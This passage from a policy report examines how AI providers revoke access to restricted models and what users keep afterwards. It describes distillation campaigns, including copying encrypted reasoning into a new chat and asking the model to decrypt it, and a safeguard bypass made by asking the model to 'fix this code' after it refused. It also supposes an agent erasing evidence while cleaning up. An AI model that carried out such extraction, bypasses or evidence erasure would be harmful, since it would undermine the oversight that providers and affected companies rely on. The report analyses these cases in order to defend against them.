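Delays can also be longer than a company tells its customers. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, deleted keys in ten trials and kept sending requests with them. Google stated on its deletion screen that a deleted key could no longer make requests, but the keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Some servers refused a key within seconds while others still accepted it. Google's newer keys for its Gemini models stopped working after about a minute, and another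 type of credential after about five seconds, so Google's size did not make the long delay unavoidable. Google first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

### How long an unsuitable user keeps access

The time for which an unsuitable user keeps access (T) has three parts:

T = D + J + min(P, L)

D is the detection delay, from when the user becomes unsuitable until the provider notices. J is the decision delay, the time the provider takes to investigate and decide what to do. P is the time the revocation takes to reach every server, and L is the time left before the credential expires. Access ends after P or L, whichever is shorter, provided the user can't renew the credential. For a key with no expiry date, L is infinite, so only P matters.

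The table gives three invented cases. The first two set P to 15 minutes, which is OpenAI's figure for changes to project settings in general, not for revocation specifically.

| Case | D | J | P | L | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testing firm starts probing companies that never hired it | 30 days | 2 days | 15 minutes | No expiry | 32 days and 15 minutes |
| A thief uses a stolen key and sets off an automatic block | 10 minutes | 0 | 15 minutes | 3 days | 25 minutes |
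| An employee misuses a token that servers accept until it expires | 1 day | 1 hour | Never arrives | 40 minutes | 1 day, 1 hour and 40 minutes |

In the first case, the 15 minutes that revocation takes are 0.03 per cent of the total time. Noticing the misuse one day earlier would save 96 times as much time as making revocation instant. In the stolen-key case, detection is fast and automatic, so propagation makes up 60 per cent of the total. Fast revocation therefore helps most when a provider already detects misuse quickly.

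Recorded cases look more like the first row. Criminals who stole AI keys from companies' software suppliers used one of the keys for about three weeks. Decisions can also be slow. Microsoft took 50 days after The Guardian's article to disable services to the Israeli unit.

Outsiders have also gained access to a restricted AI model. Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos on 7 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Slow propagation can't explain much of those 14 days, which are more than 1,300 times as long as OpenAI's 15 minutes.

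Better records would help a provider notice problems sooner. In response to the Mythos case, IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) recommended logs that show which model someone used and why, as well as who got in. Customers can also report problems. The terms on OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of its cybersecurity application page, impose reporting duties much like those in the company's biology programme. A prompt report could shorten D for a stolen key, but a customer that is misusing its own access is unlikely to report itself.

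A provider can also put the dangerous capability on hold at the first flag, without waiting for its own decision. The testing firm would then lose that capability after 30 days and 15 minutes, and the two-day investigation would take place during the hold.

### What replacing keys every week achieves

Anthropic requires some approved organisations to replace their keys at least every seven days, which limits a thief's access even if nobody notices the theft. If the organisation disables each old key when it creates a new one, the thief loses access at the next replacement, or sooner if the provider revokes the key. A thief who takes a key at a random point in a seven-day cycle can use it for 3.5 days on average.

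Weekly replacement has almost no benefit when the provider discovers the theft quickly and can disable the key at once. In the 25-minute case above, the replacement would have only a 0.25 per cent chance of happening before the revocation took effect. On average, it would shorten the thief's access by about two seconds.

Weekly replacement also does nothing about an approved user who has become unsuitable, because that user receives the new key.

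### Agents and queued jobs

An AI agent may call a model hundreds of times during one task. If the provider checks permission at every call, revocation stops the agent at its next call. If it checks only when the session begins, the agent may keep its access until the task is finished. In OpenAI's Agents API, customers select the access programme once per session, so OpenAI would need to keep checking the underlying approval during the session to revoke access promptly.

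Long connections can also delay the withdrawal of access in other services. PayPal's gateway carries voice calls of up to 30 minutes over a single connection. If access were checked only at the start, a revoked user could stay connected for the rest of the call. Microsoft says that when several people edit a document together, a person may keep access after a policy change until they close the document.

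Stopping an agent abruptly can cause damage. Suppose the testing firm's agent has created an administrator account on a client's server as part of an authorised test. If the provider cuts the agent off before it deletes the account, a real intruder might find it. If the provider is revoking access because of a lapsed security setting or a new rule, it could let the agent clean up under ordinary safeguards. If it suspects an attack, it should stop the agent immediately, since the agent could erase evidence under the guise of cleaning up.

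Agents can also start other agents and pass credentials to them. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that systems rarely verify these handovers cryptographically. Disabling one agent's key may leave the others with access, so withdrawing access from the whole project is safer.

A queued job can also run after access has been revoked. Suppose the firm submits 5,000 files for analysis at 5 p.m., the provider revokes the firm's access at 6 p.m., and the job starts at 2 a.m. A server that checked permission only on submission would still process every file, starting eight hours after the revocation. The provider should check permission again when the job starts and before releasing the results. The provider cannot take back results the firm has already downloaded.

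### Cloud resellers and fine-tuned models

When a customer uses a model through another company's cloud, the company that approved the customer may not control the access key. For example, AWS's *Daybreak Red* explains that customers who want GPT-5.6 Cyber on Amazon's Bedrock service must enrol with OpenAI and then request access from Amazon. They create a long-term key in Amazon's console. OpenAI's terms let it suspend a Bedrock customer, but Amazon's servers have to reject the customer's requests for the suspension to take effect.

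The time one company takes to inform the other adds to P. In a hypothetical arrangement where Amazon received an updated list of approved customers once a day, this step would add 12 hours on average and up to 24. An automatic message of the kind Cappalli and Tulshibagwale define could reduce that to minutes. The provider also needs to know every route by which a customer gets access, because an organisation that loses direct access might still have a working key from a cloud company.

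Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own examples, creates a different difficulty. The provider often hosts the fine-tuned version and can refuse requests to it as easily as to any other, as long as its records link the version to the original approval. Stepping the customer down to ordinary settings is harder. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model, while controls outside it can persist. Restoring ordinary settings might therefore leave the customer with a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the provider would have to disable the fine-tuned version altogether. OpenAI avoids the problem for GPT-5.6 Cyber, since neither OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* nor Amazon's page for the model offers fine-tuning.

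### One bad employee

If one of the testing firm's thirty employees misuses the model, the firm can often withdraw that person's access more precisely than the provider can. OpenAI gives administrators separate controls for employees' logins and for projects whose software uses keys. An employee who has copied a project's key could keep using it after the firm removed their login, so the firm also has to replace the key. The list of approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber would help, because a copied key would not work from the employee's home.

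OpenAI's per-user identifiers let it restrict a single employee, but the employee's organisation assigns the identifiers. Although an honest firm would block the employee too, a complicit one could give the same person a new identifier the next day. OpenAI would then have reason to revoke the firm's whole approval.

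## What cannot be taken back after access ends?

Withdrawing access stops a user's future requests, but the user keeps everything the model has already produced for them. If a provider cuts off the security-testing firm after a year, the firm still has the answers from 4,800 sessions. It may also have a list of flaws in other companies' systems, tools it built with the model, and enough questions and answers to help train a model of its own. If the provider had given it the model's weights, it would have those too.

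### Saved answers

A saved answer helps only with the question it answered, and many answers go out of date. A report on the weak points of a network is of little use once the owner has replaced the servers. Some answers stay useful much longer. For example, a method for altering a virus could still work decades later.

The provider can demand that the user delete its saved answers if the contract allows it. It can't easily check whether the user has complied, because staff may have copied answers into emails, reports and backups. It could ask a director to sign a statement that the firm has deleted everything. This would give an honest firm a reason to search properly, and a false statement would be a further breach.

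A deletion demand can also conflict with the customer's ownership of its work. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, offers model contract terms, written from the customer's side, that give the customer sole ownership of outputs made specifically for it. A provider that wants a right to deletion should therefore negotiate it before granting access. It could require deletion only of answers that used a restricted capability, since deleting a firm's ordinary paperwork would not protect anyone.

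### Software flaws and tools

Knowledge of a software flaw is useful to an attacker until someone repairs the flaw, so a provider can make that knowledge less useful without the user's cooperation. It can search its logs for flaws the model found and warn the software's owners. Suppose the testing firm knows of 40 unrepaired flaws, the logs identify 30 of them, and the owners repair 24 within a month. The firm can still exploit 16, including 10 that the provider doesn't know about. If the firm had zero data retention, the provider might not be able to identify any.

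A tool that calls the model stops working properly when access ends, but a program that the model merely wrote keeps running. The provider can go to the authorities, and it can describe the program to security companies so that their products recognise it, although the user may alter the code to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

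### Datasets and rival models

A large collection of answers can be worth more than the same answers used separately, because a developer can use it for distillation, which means training a new model on the answers. Deleting the dataset would prevent the harm only if it happened before training, because deletion doesn't change a model that has already learnt from the answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The developers targeted Claude's strengths, such as coding, reasoning and tool use. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produces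 training data directly. Anthropic attributed each campaign to its developer with high confidence, based on evidence such as network addresses and request metadata.

Bans did not keep the developers out for long. They used proxy services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but could not recover the answers MiniMax had already collected. The responses Anthropic listed all concern future requests: better detection, sharing information with other companies and authorities, stricter verification, and making outputs less useful for distillation.

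These were fraudulent accounts, not approved users who had changed. The case is still relevant to special access programmes because Anthropic named security research programmes among the routes that people most often exploited to set them up.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt to get the model's protected reasoning, an internal record of working through a task that users were never supposed to see. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, then asked the model to decrypt it and write it out.

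OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it observed 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when it says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot AI, but gave no technical evidence. OpenAI banned accounts, tightened sign-up controls, expanded network monitoring and fixed the bug, but these measures would not remove reasoning that the operators had already saved.

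OpenAI later tested how much such material helps a rival. It published *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026, and a Chinese news report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), describes the experiment. OpenAI trained one copy of a smaller model on a stronger model's exact reasoning and another on the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The copy trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. After some further training, it still led when both copies had the most computation to work with, but the other copy did better when both had less.

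Training a model on reasoning from purely defensive tasks also taught it skills useful for attacks. A user could therefore keep to an approved defensive purpose and still end up with material for training an offensive model.

The experiment compared two kinds of training material, so it doesn't establish how much distillation helps a rival overall. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that DeepSeek is among China's most powerful models even though its developer had far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two developers. Even a modest gain in capability could be dangerous, because a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026).

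### Legal action over distillation

A provider can treat distillation as a breach of contract. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had concluded that the distillation campaigns they detected broke their terms of service. But winning damages would not delete the rival model, and a provider may struggle to find the person behind a fraudulent account. Suing an approved user is easier because the provider has already confirmed that user's identity.

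Sokhansanj considers other kinds of legal claim mostly weak. Distillation does not copy the model's code, AI outputs have copyright protection only if a human contributed enough to them, and ordinary answers are not trade secrets because anyone with an account can get them. Sokhansanj accepted that hidden reasoning would be different, but in July 2026 saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining it. OpenAI's September report described distillers doing so, so a trade secret claim over hidden reasoning now looks stronger.

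Sokhansanj argues that using false accounts to get round a ban could also violate US computer fraud law, although an ordinary breach of a website's terms generally does not. Revoking access can therefore strengthen a provider's legal position if the user comes back under another name.

These remedies are harder to use against a company abroad. On 9 September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected US accusations of distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique.

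### Making outputs less useful for training

A provider can't take back an answer, but it may try to limit what a rival could learn from it. OpenAI now gives its models more protection against attempts to extract their reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attacks on reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, the 16,000 prompts from July would have led to 8,640 successes against the first model and 32 against the second. O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

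*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes changing how a model generates its reasoning so that other models learn less from it, while the original model stays about as accurate. In one test, where the original model was 80 per cent accurate, this reduced the accuracy of a model trained on its outputs from 62 to about 45 per cent. The speaker in a talk on the paper expected that people could get round the method.

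A provider could also make such changes only for users it suspects. eSecurity Planet reports that three US security agencies recommend altering responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation. But a wrongly suspected customer could get worse answers without knowing why.

### A copy of the model

A copy of the weights is the most lasting thing a user can hold, because the user can keep asking it new questions indefinitely. Some developers give customers a copy to run on their own computers without releasing the model to the public. The toolkit by Bridge and colleagues includes terms for this arrangement as well as for hosted services.

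The provider knows who has a private copy, so it can end the licence, demand deletion and sue if the customer refuses. But an honest customer is much more likely to comply than one that has started misusing the model. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be careful about partners with access to model weights.

Fine-tuning can complicate a deletion demand. Under the toolkit's terms, the provider owns the model and the customer owns its customisations, but the weights of a fine-tuned copy may combine the two. The contract should specify what happens to the copy when the licence ends. If the customer keeps it anyway, the provider can still inform the authorities and warn likely targets about what the model can do.

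### Copies designed to expire

The simplest way to make a copy expire is a time-limited licence. Commercial software often enforces one by checking the date or contacting the seller's server, and a provider could distribute a model inside a program that does the same. However, someone who extracts the weights can run them in another program that doesn't check the licence.

Another approach is to build the check into the model. In a Philips patent application, *Machine Learning Model Validation and Authentication*, Stapleton and Tahmasebi Maraghoosh (2020) propose adding gates between the layers of a neural network. The user enters a digital key along with the data. If the key is right, each gate multiplies the numbers passing through it by one, leaving them unchanged. Otherwise, it multiplies them by zero, so the next layer gets nothing useful.

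Different keys could unlock different parts of a model. In one of the application's medical examples, a nurse's credentials would produce an image with areas of possible concern marked, while a radiologist's would also produce a judgement of whether each area was malignant.

This proposed design would not reliably end a customer's access. The application's claims don't include an expiry date for the key, so a key could still work after the licence ends. A provider could add a date, but a customer who can edit the model could remove the gates or fix their values at one.

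Encrypted deployment on verified hardware is meant to prevent such editing. The provider sends the weights in encrypted form, and the customer's chip sends back a signed report identifying itself and the software it is running. If the report is satisfactory and the customer is still approved, the provider's server releases a temporary key. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory, where the customer can't read them, and has to request a new key before the old one expires.

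Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with protected memory and signed reports. A provider would still have to design a way to tie the decryption key to a continuing judgement of the customer's suitability. If the key lasted 24 hours, the customer could keep using the model for up to a day after revocation. A key that expired sooner would reduce that time but make honest customers more vulnerable to a failure of the provider's server.

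The customer has physical possession of the machine, which gives a skilled attacker time to tamper with it. If someone extracts the decrypted weights even once, later key expiries have no effect on that copy. The hardware also doesn't stop a customer from saving the model's answers and using them for distillation. If the prompts stay on the customer's computers, the provider may be able to switch the model off but have little evidence of when to do so.

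### Limits on volume

A provider can also limit how much users can take away before they have earned its trust. Such limits are easy to apply to a hosted model, but how well they work against distillation depends on how many accounts a user can open.

The table compares the cases above with a spring 2026 campaign against Anthropic, which the company attributed to Alibaba. The campaign figures come from Risky Business' *America won't beat the distillation ecosystem*.

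| Campaign | Accounts or users | Exchanges or prompts | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, reported February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24 and 25 July 2026 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

Alibaba's campaign lasted 45 days, and its accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy honest user could easily exceed. If Anthropic had limited every account to 100 exchanges until it had verified the user, the 24,000 accounts in the first campaign would have produced at most 2.4 million exchanges, and reaching 16 million would have taken 160,000 accounts. The same limit would not have affected the average user in the OpenAI campaign, who sent only four suspicious prompts in two days.

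Limits on accounts can make limits on volume more effective. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that in early November OpenAI began restricting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. OpenAI also tries to ban whole networks of connected accounts, and 新智元 puts the total at thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week. An access programme that verifies organisations makes extra accounts harder to get.

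### Stricter checks before irreversible delivery

Under the earlier rule for approving a user, p < B / (B + H), a provider should be more cautious about handing over a copy of a model than about hosting it. Suppose a legitimate customer gains 1 unit of benefit a month for two years, so B is 24. A malicious customer does 100 units of harm a month. If the provider hosts the model and cuts off the malicious customer after two months, H is 200 and the limit on p is about 11 per cent. If the customer has a copy that stays dangerous for the full two years, H is 2,400 and the limit is about 1 per cent.

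Even a strict check before delivery can't rule out a later change of purpose. Suppose the check is perfect and 1 per cent of customers turn to misuse each year. Within two years, about 2 per cent would have done so, with an average of one year left in that period to misuse the model. The expected harm from each delivered copy would be about 24 units (2 per cent of the 1,200 units caused by a year of misuse), which cancels out the benefit. For a hosted model that the provider cuts off after two months of misuse, the expected harm would be about 4 units.

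With these numbers, the provider should keep the model on its own servers even if its entry check never makes a mistake. If a customer needs a copy, the provider could deliver one without the most dangerous capability, perhaps by leaving out a module from a network like the one Roland and colleagues built. The customer might be able to restore some of that capability through further training.

The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to hosted models. The testing firm could start with access that lets it find and repair flaws. It would then have to provide a client's signed permission before the model writes a working exploit that the firm can keep.

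## What happens to users who lose access, and what are they owed?

An honest user who loses access to a model can also lose prepaid credit, saved conversations and any product that depends on the model. Providers have treated these users very differently depending on why access ended.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved partners could use it, for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States.

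The government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat without giving details, according to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

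The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. *Total Recall*, by the research firm Forrester, argues that a provider with citizenship records could have barred only foreign users. Customers and the companies that host or resell the models would have had to enforce the same restriction.

The provider would have needed to know the nationality of everyone who used each account, not just the person who opened it. If each of the security-testing firm's thirty employees independently has a 10 per cent chance of being a foreign national, the chance that the firm employs none is only about 4 per cent (0.9^30). Collecting this information in advance would intrude on every customer's staff to prepare for an order that might never be issued.

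Some American organisations regained access first. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. These were "trusted" organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, but *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) noted that the administration had not explained publicly how it was selecting them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, more than 18 days after it went offline. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its other partners, who had to wait longer even though they had passed the company's vetting.

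### Arguments over the order

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* linked the decision to a suspicion that a Chinese group had already accessed Mythos, though it was unclear how the White House had learned of this. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

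Officials also blamed the company's conduct. One told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A source close to the company said Anthropic had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. If the officials were right, customers lost access partly because of how their provider behaved in a negotiation, which no customer could have predicted or influenced.

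Many security experts thought the government had overreacted. The bypass consisted of asking the model to "fix this code" after it had refused to review the same code for security issues, and it took several manual steps, according to Forrester. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he had found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

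More than 100 experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process. They argued that removing the best defensive tools without good reason was dangerous while rivals were advancing quickly (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

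The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technology, and one expert told Reuters that the department had never before used the power it invoked. Other experts pointed out that customers usually reach AI models remotely, and that the export regulations do not control remote access.

The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The new classifier suggests that a narrower remedy was possible, but Anthropic did not have it ready on 12 June. Whether a temporary withdrawal was reasonable therefore depends on how dangerous the bypass was, and the public evidence favours the critics. But the government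 never published evidence for its fears about foreign intelligence, so outsiders can't rule out that it knew more than they did.

Reviewing a model before release would spare customers this kind of interruption. OpenAI took this approach on 26 June when, at the administration's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers. Everyone else had to wait, but nobody lost a tool they already relied on.

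### A researcher and his television

Providers also cut off users by mistake. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI deactivated the account of a security researcher known online as log4j, citing "Cyber Abuse". He said he had only been reverse-engineering his own 2025 Samsung television to work out how its software operates. The account held about $500 of credit.

OpenAI restored the account on 3 November, 11 days later, and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The Chinese news report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (新智元, 2026) relies on the banned researcher's posts and his screenshot of OpenAI's email for these events. An OpenAI researcher had said on 26 October that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the boundary was hard to draw, and that the company had never banned reverse engineering in Codex, its coding tool. *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying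 to Remove Surveillance Ads* (Puri, 2026) also reported that OpenAI called the Codex blocks accidental.

The researcher had an unusual advantage. He was well known, he had described the television project publicly two days before the ban, and his complaint started a wide argument among programmers. It isn't clear whether the publicity led OpenAI to reconsider the ban or an ordinary appeal would have worked as quickly. An employee of the testing firm could not make the same public case because the work is confidential.

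A single fault can also affect many users at once. A technical fault wrongly suspended accounts in June 2026, and OpenAI later removed some Daybreak users' access because of an error in its verification.

### Why appeal figures understate mistakes

Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts, receiving 52,000 appeals and reversing 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025. The reversals amounted to about 3.3 per cent of appeals and 0.12 per cent of all bans. In the first half of 2026 it reversed 42,000 bans, about 25 times as many.

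Neither percentage measures how often Anthropic bans someone wrongly. Many wrongly banned users never appeal, because they don't know how, don't expect to succeed or find it easier to switch to another model. The provider may also reject a valid appeal, especially if the reviewer sees only the evidence that led to the ban.

Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If a tenth of the wrongly banned users and a tenth of the rest appeal, the provider receives 1,000 appeals, 100 of them from wrongly banned users. If reviewers recognise half of those mistakes, they reverse 50 bans. The provider could report that 5 per cent of appeals succeeded and that it reversed 0.5 per cent of bans, although 10 per cent of its bans were wrong.

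The same 50 reversals would also occur if only 50 bans were wrong and all 50 users appealed successfully. If each reversal corrects a real mistake, at least as many bans were wrong as were reversed, but the reversals don't show how many more. The rise to 42,000 is just as hard to interpret, since more bans, easier appeals or more careful reviewers could each have caused it.

Fake accounts distort the figures further. If a provider bans 24,000 accounts opened for a distillation campaign and nobody appeals, the share of bans it reverses falls even if it treats honest users no better. Because approved users' honest work more often resembles an attack, the share of wrongful bans could also be much higher among them than among the public.

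A provider could estimate the error rate better by drawing a random sample of bans and having new reviewers investigate each one, whether or not the user appealed. If they found 30 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the estimate would be 3 per cent, give or take about 1 percentage point. The reviewers would also need to contact some of the users, because they might not be able to recognise every mistake from the provider's records. A separate sample for each access programme would show whether bans on approved users are mistaken more often than other bans.

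### When the user is a competitor

In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf made a coding tool that ran on several companies' models, and news outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic gave less than five days' notice and that Windsurf had wanted to pay for its full capacity.

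Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that the company was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners. He also said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July, Cognition bought the company instead, and Claude returned to the product. This suggests that Windsurf's expected owner mattered at least as much as the shortage.

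Around the end of July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. An Anthropic spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in violation of terms that prohibit customers from building competing products with Claude. OpenAI answered that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry, and that its own models remained available to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

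Both companies therefore accepted testing but disagreed about whether OpenAI had gone beyond it. OpenAI's usage records might show whether it had, but outsiders have not seen them.

A company may choose its customers for commercial reasons, and Anthropic did not present either decision as a response to dangerous use. The cases still matter for access programmes because a provider's rules often let it end an approval at its sole discretion. If a provider cut off a rival's security team under such a rule, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was safety or commercial interest. The provider could reduce suspicion by recording its reason at the time and letting someone outside the company check it.

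### Notice and time to move

Advance notice is most useful when nobody suspects the user of wrongdoing. A provider that changes its ownership rules, retires a model or ends a commercial relationship can usually give customers several weeks' notice without putting anyone in danger. If the provider suspects a user of carrying out an attack, even a day's notice could give the user time to finish it.

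Contracts make a similar distinction. In 2025, Anthropic's Commercial Terms required the company to give 30 days' notice before ending a contract without a particular reason. They also let it suspend a customer over a suspected violation or a legal prohibition after only reasonable efforts to give notice, and excluded liability for losses caused by the suspension. Windsurf may have had a separate agreement. A provider could give 30 days' notice to approved users who become ineligible through no fault of their own, and suspend only the riskiest capability in the meantime.

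A government order can make it impossible for a provider to give customers notice. Forrester warns that the law may even forbid the provider from telling them that an order is coming. Forrester thinks the June withdrawal did little damage to large companies because the models were three days old and few of those companies had built anything on them. A year later, the same order could have stopped products that thousands of people used.

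Customers can prepare by testing a second model in advance and listing all software that depends on the first. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advice to businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds that a customer should record when access stopped and which model replaced it. Switching can require new checks, since a customer's contracts or industry rules may restrict which models can handle its data.

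Approved users find it harder to switch providers than ordinary users do. The testing firm could move its everyday writing to another model in an afternoon, but for penetration testing it would need a second provider's approval. It could apply to two programmes from the start, though each would then have to monitor the firm while seeing only part of its work.

### Refunds and saved work

After the June withdrawal, Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded their plans between 9 and 14 June. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, said they had to cancel by 20 June. The models did not return until 1 July, so these customers had to decide without knowing whether or when they would get what they had paid for. A deadline after the models returned, or after Anthropic announced that they would not, would have been fairer.

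The offer seems to have been an exception, since Anthropic normally treats payments as non-refundable unless its terms provide otherwise. Anthropic says customers in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom may receive a refund within 14 days of purchase, reduced according to how much they have used the service. This doesn't help long-standing subscribers who lose access.

A fair refund would cover at least the service that an innocent user paid for but did not receive. For example, someone who pays $200 for a 30-day month and loses access after 10 days has about $133 of unused service. A provider can reasonably keep a proven misuser's money, but when it suspends someone, it often doesn't know whether they misused the service. It could hold the unused balance until the appeal ends.

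Users who lose an account can also lose saved work, which can be worth more than the subscription. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) collected unverified reports from people who lost accounts on 7 November. Most said they had received no email beforehand, and one developer reported losing access to years of saved chats. Some of the accounts were shared team accounts, so a person could lose their history because of what a colleague did.

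A provider could let users download their data after their access to the model ends, but a misuser's history may include working exploits or instructions for making something dangerous, and the download would give them a copy. The provider could release the user's own uploads and ordinary conversations immediately and hold back answers that used a restricted capability until it had finished its review. Downloads would not help customers with zero data retention, who have to keep their own records.

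### European law on bans and suspensions

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on how online services must treat users they cut off. Three of its laws look relevant, but each has gaps that matter for approved users of AI models.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. If a hosting service suspends an account because the user's information is illegal or breaks its terms, it must explain the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. A chatbot that keeps a user's files and conversations is arguably a hosting service, but a service that processes a request and then deletes it probably is not.

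The stronger rights in Articles 20 and 21 apply even more narrowly, to online platforms, meaning hosting services that spread users' information to the public. They include a free internal complaint, which software alone may not decide, and access to an independent dispute body. A provider might qualify as a platform for a feature that publishes users' custom chatbots, but the testing firm's private conversations about a client's network would fit that definition poorly. Article 17 would not cover a ban based only on who owns the firm, because the reason would be unrelated to information the firm supplied.

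The EU's 2019 regulation on platforms and business users protects businesses that use an online service to reach consumers, such as a shop selling through a marketplace. Providers must give these businesses reasons for a suspension and usually 30 days' notice of a termination. The testing firm buys a tool for its own work, so the regulation would not help it. A business that sold its services to consumers through an app store inside a chatbot would have a better claim. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

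The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, so it gives the firm itself no rights. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When the article allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

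Losing a tool needed to earn a living could be significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, though losing a chatbot used for a hobby may not be. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over alleged fraud, and found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic. A self-employed security tester who lost access after an automated flag could make a similar argument. The provider could rebut it by pointing to a human reviewer, but only if that reviewer had real power to change the outcome.

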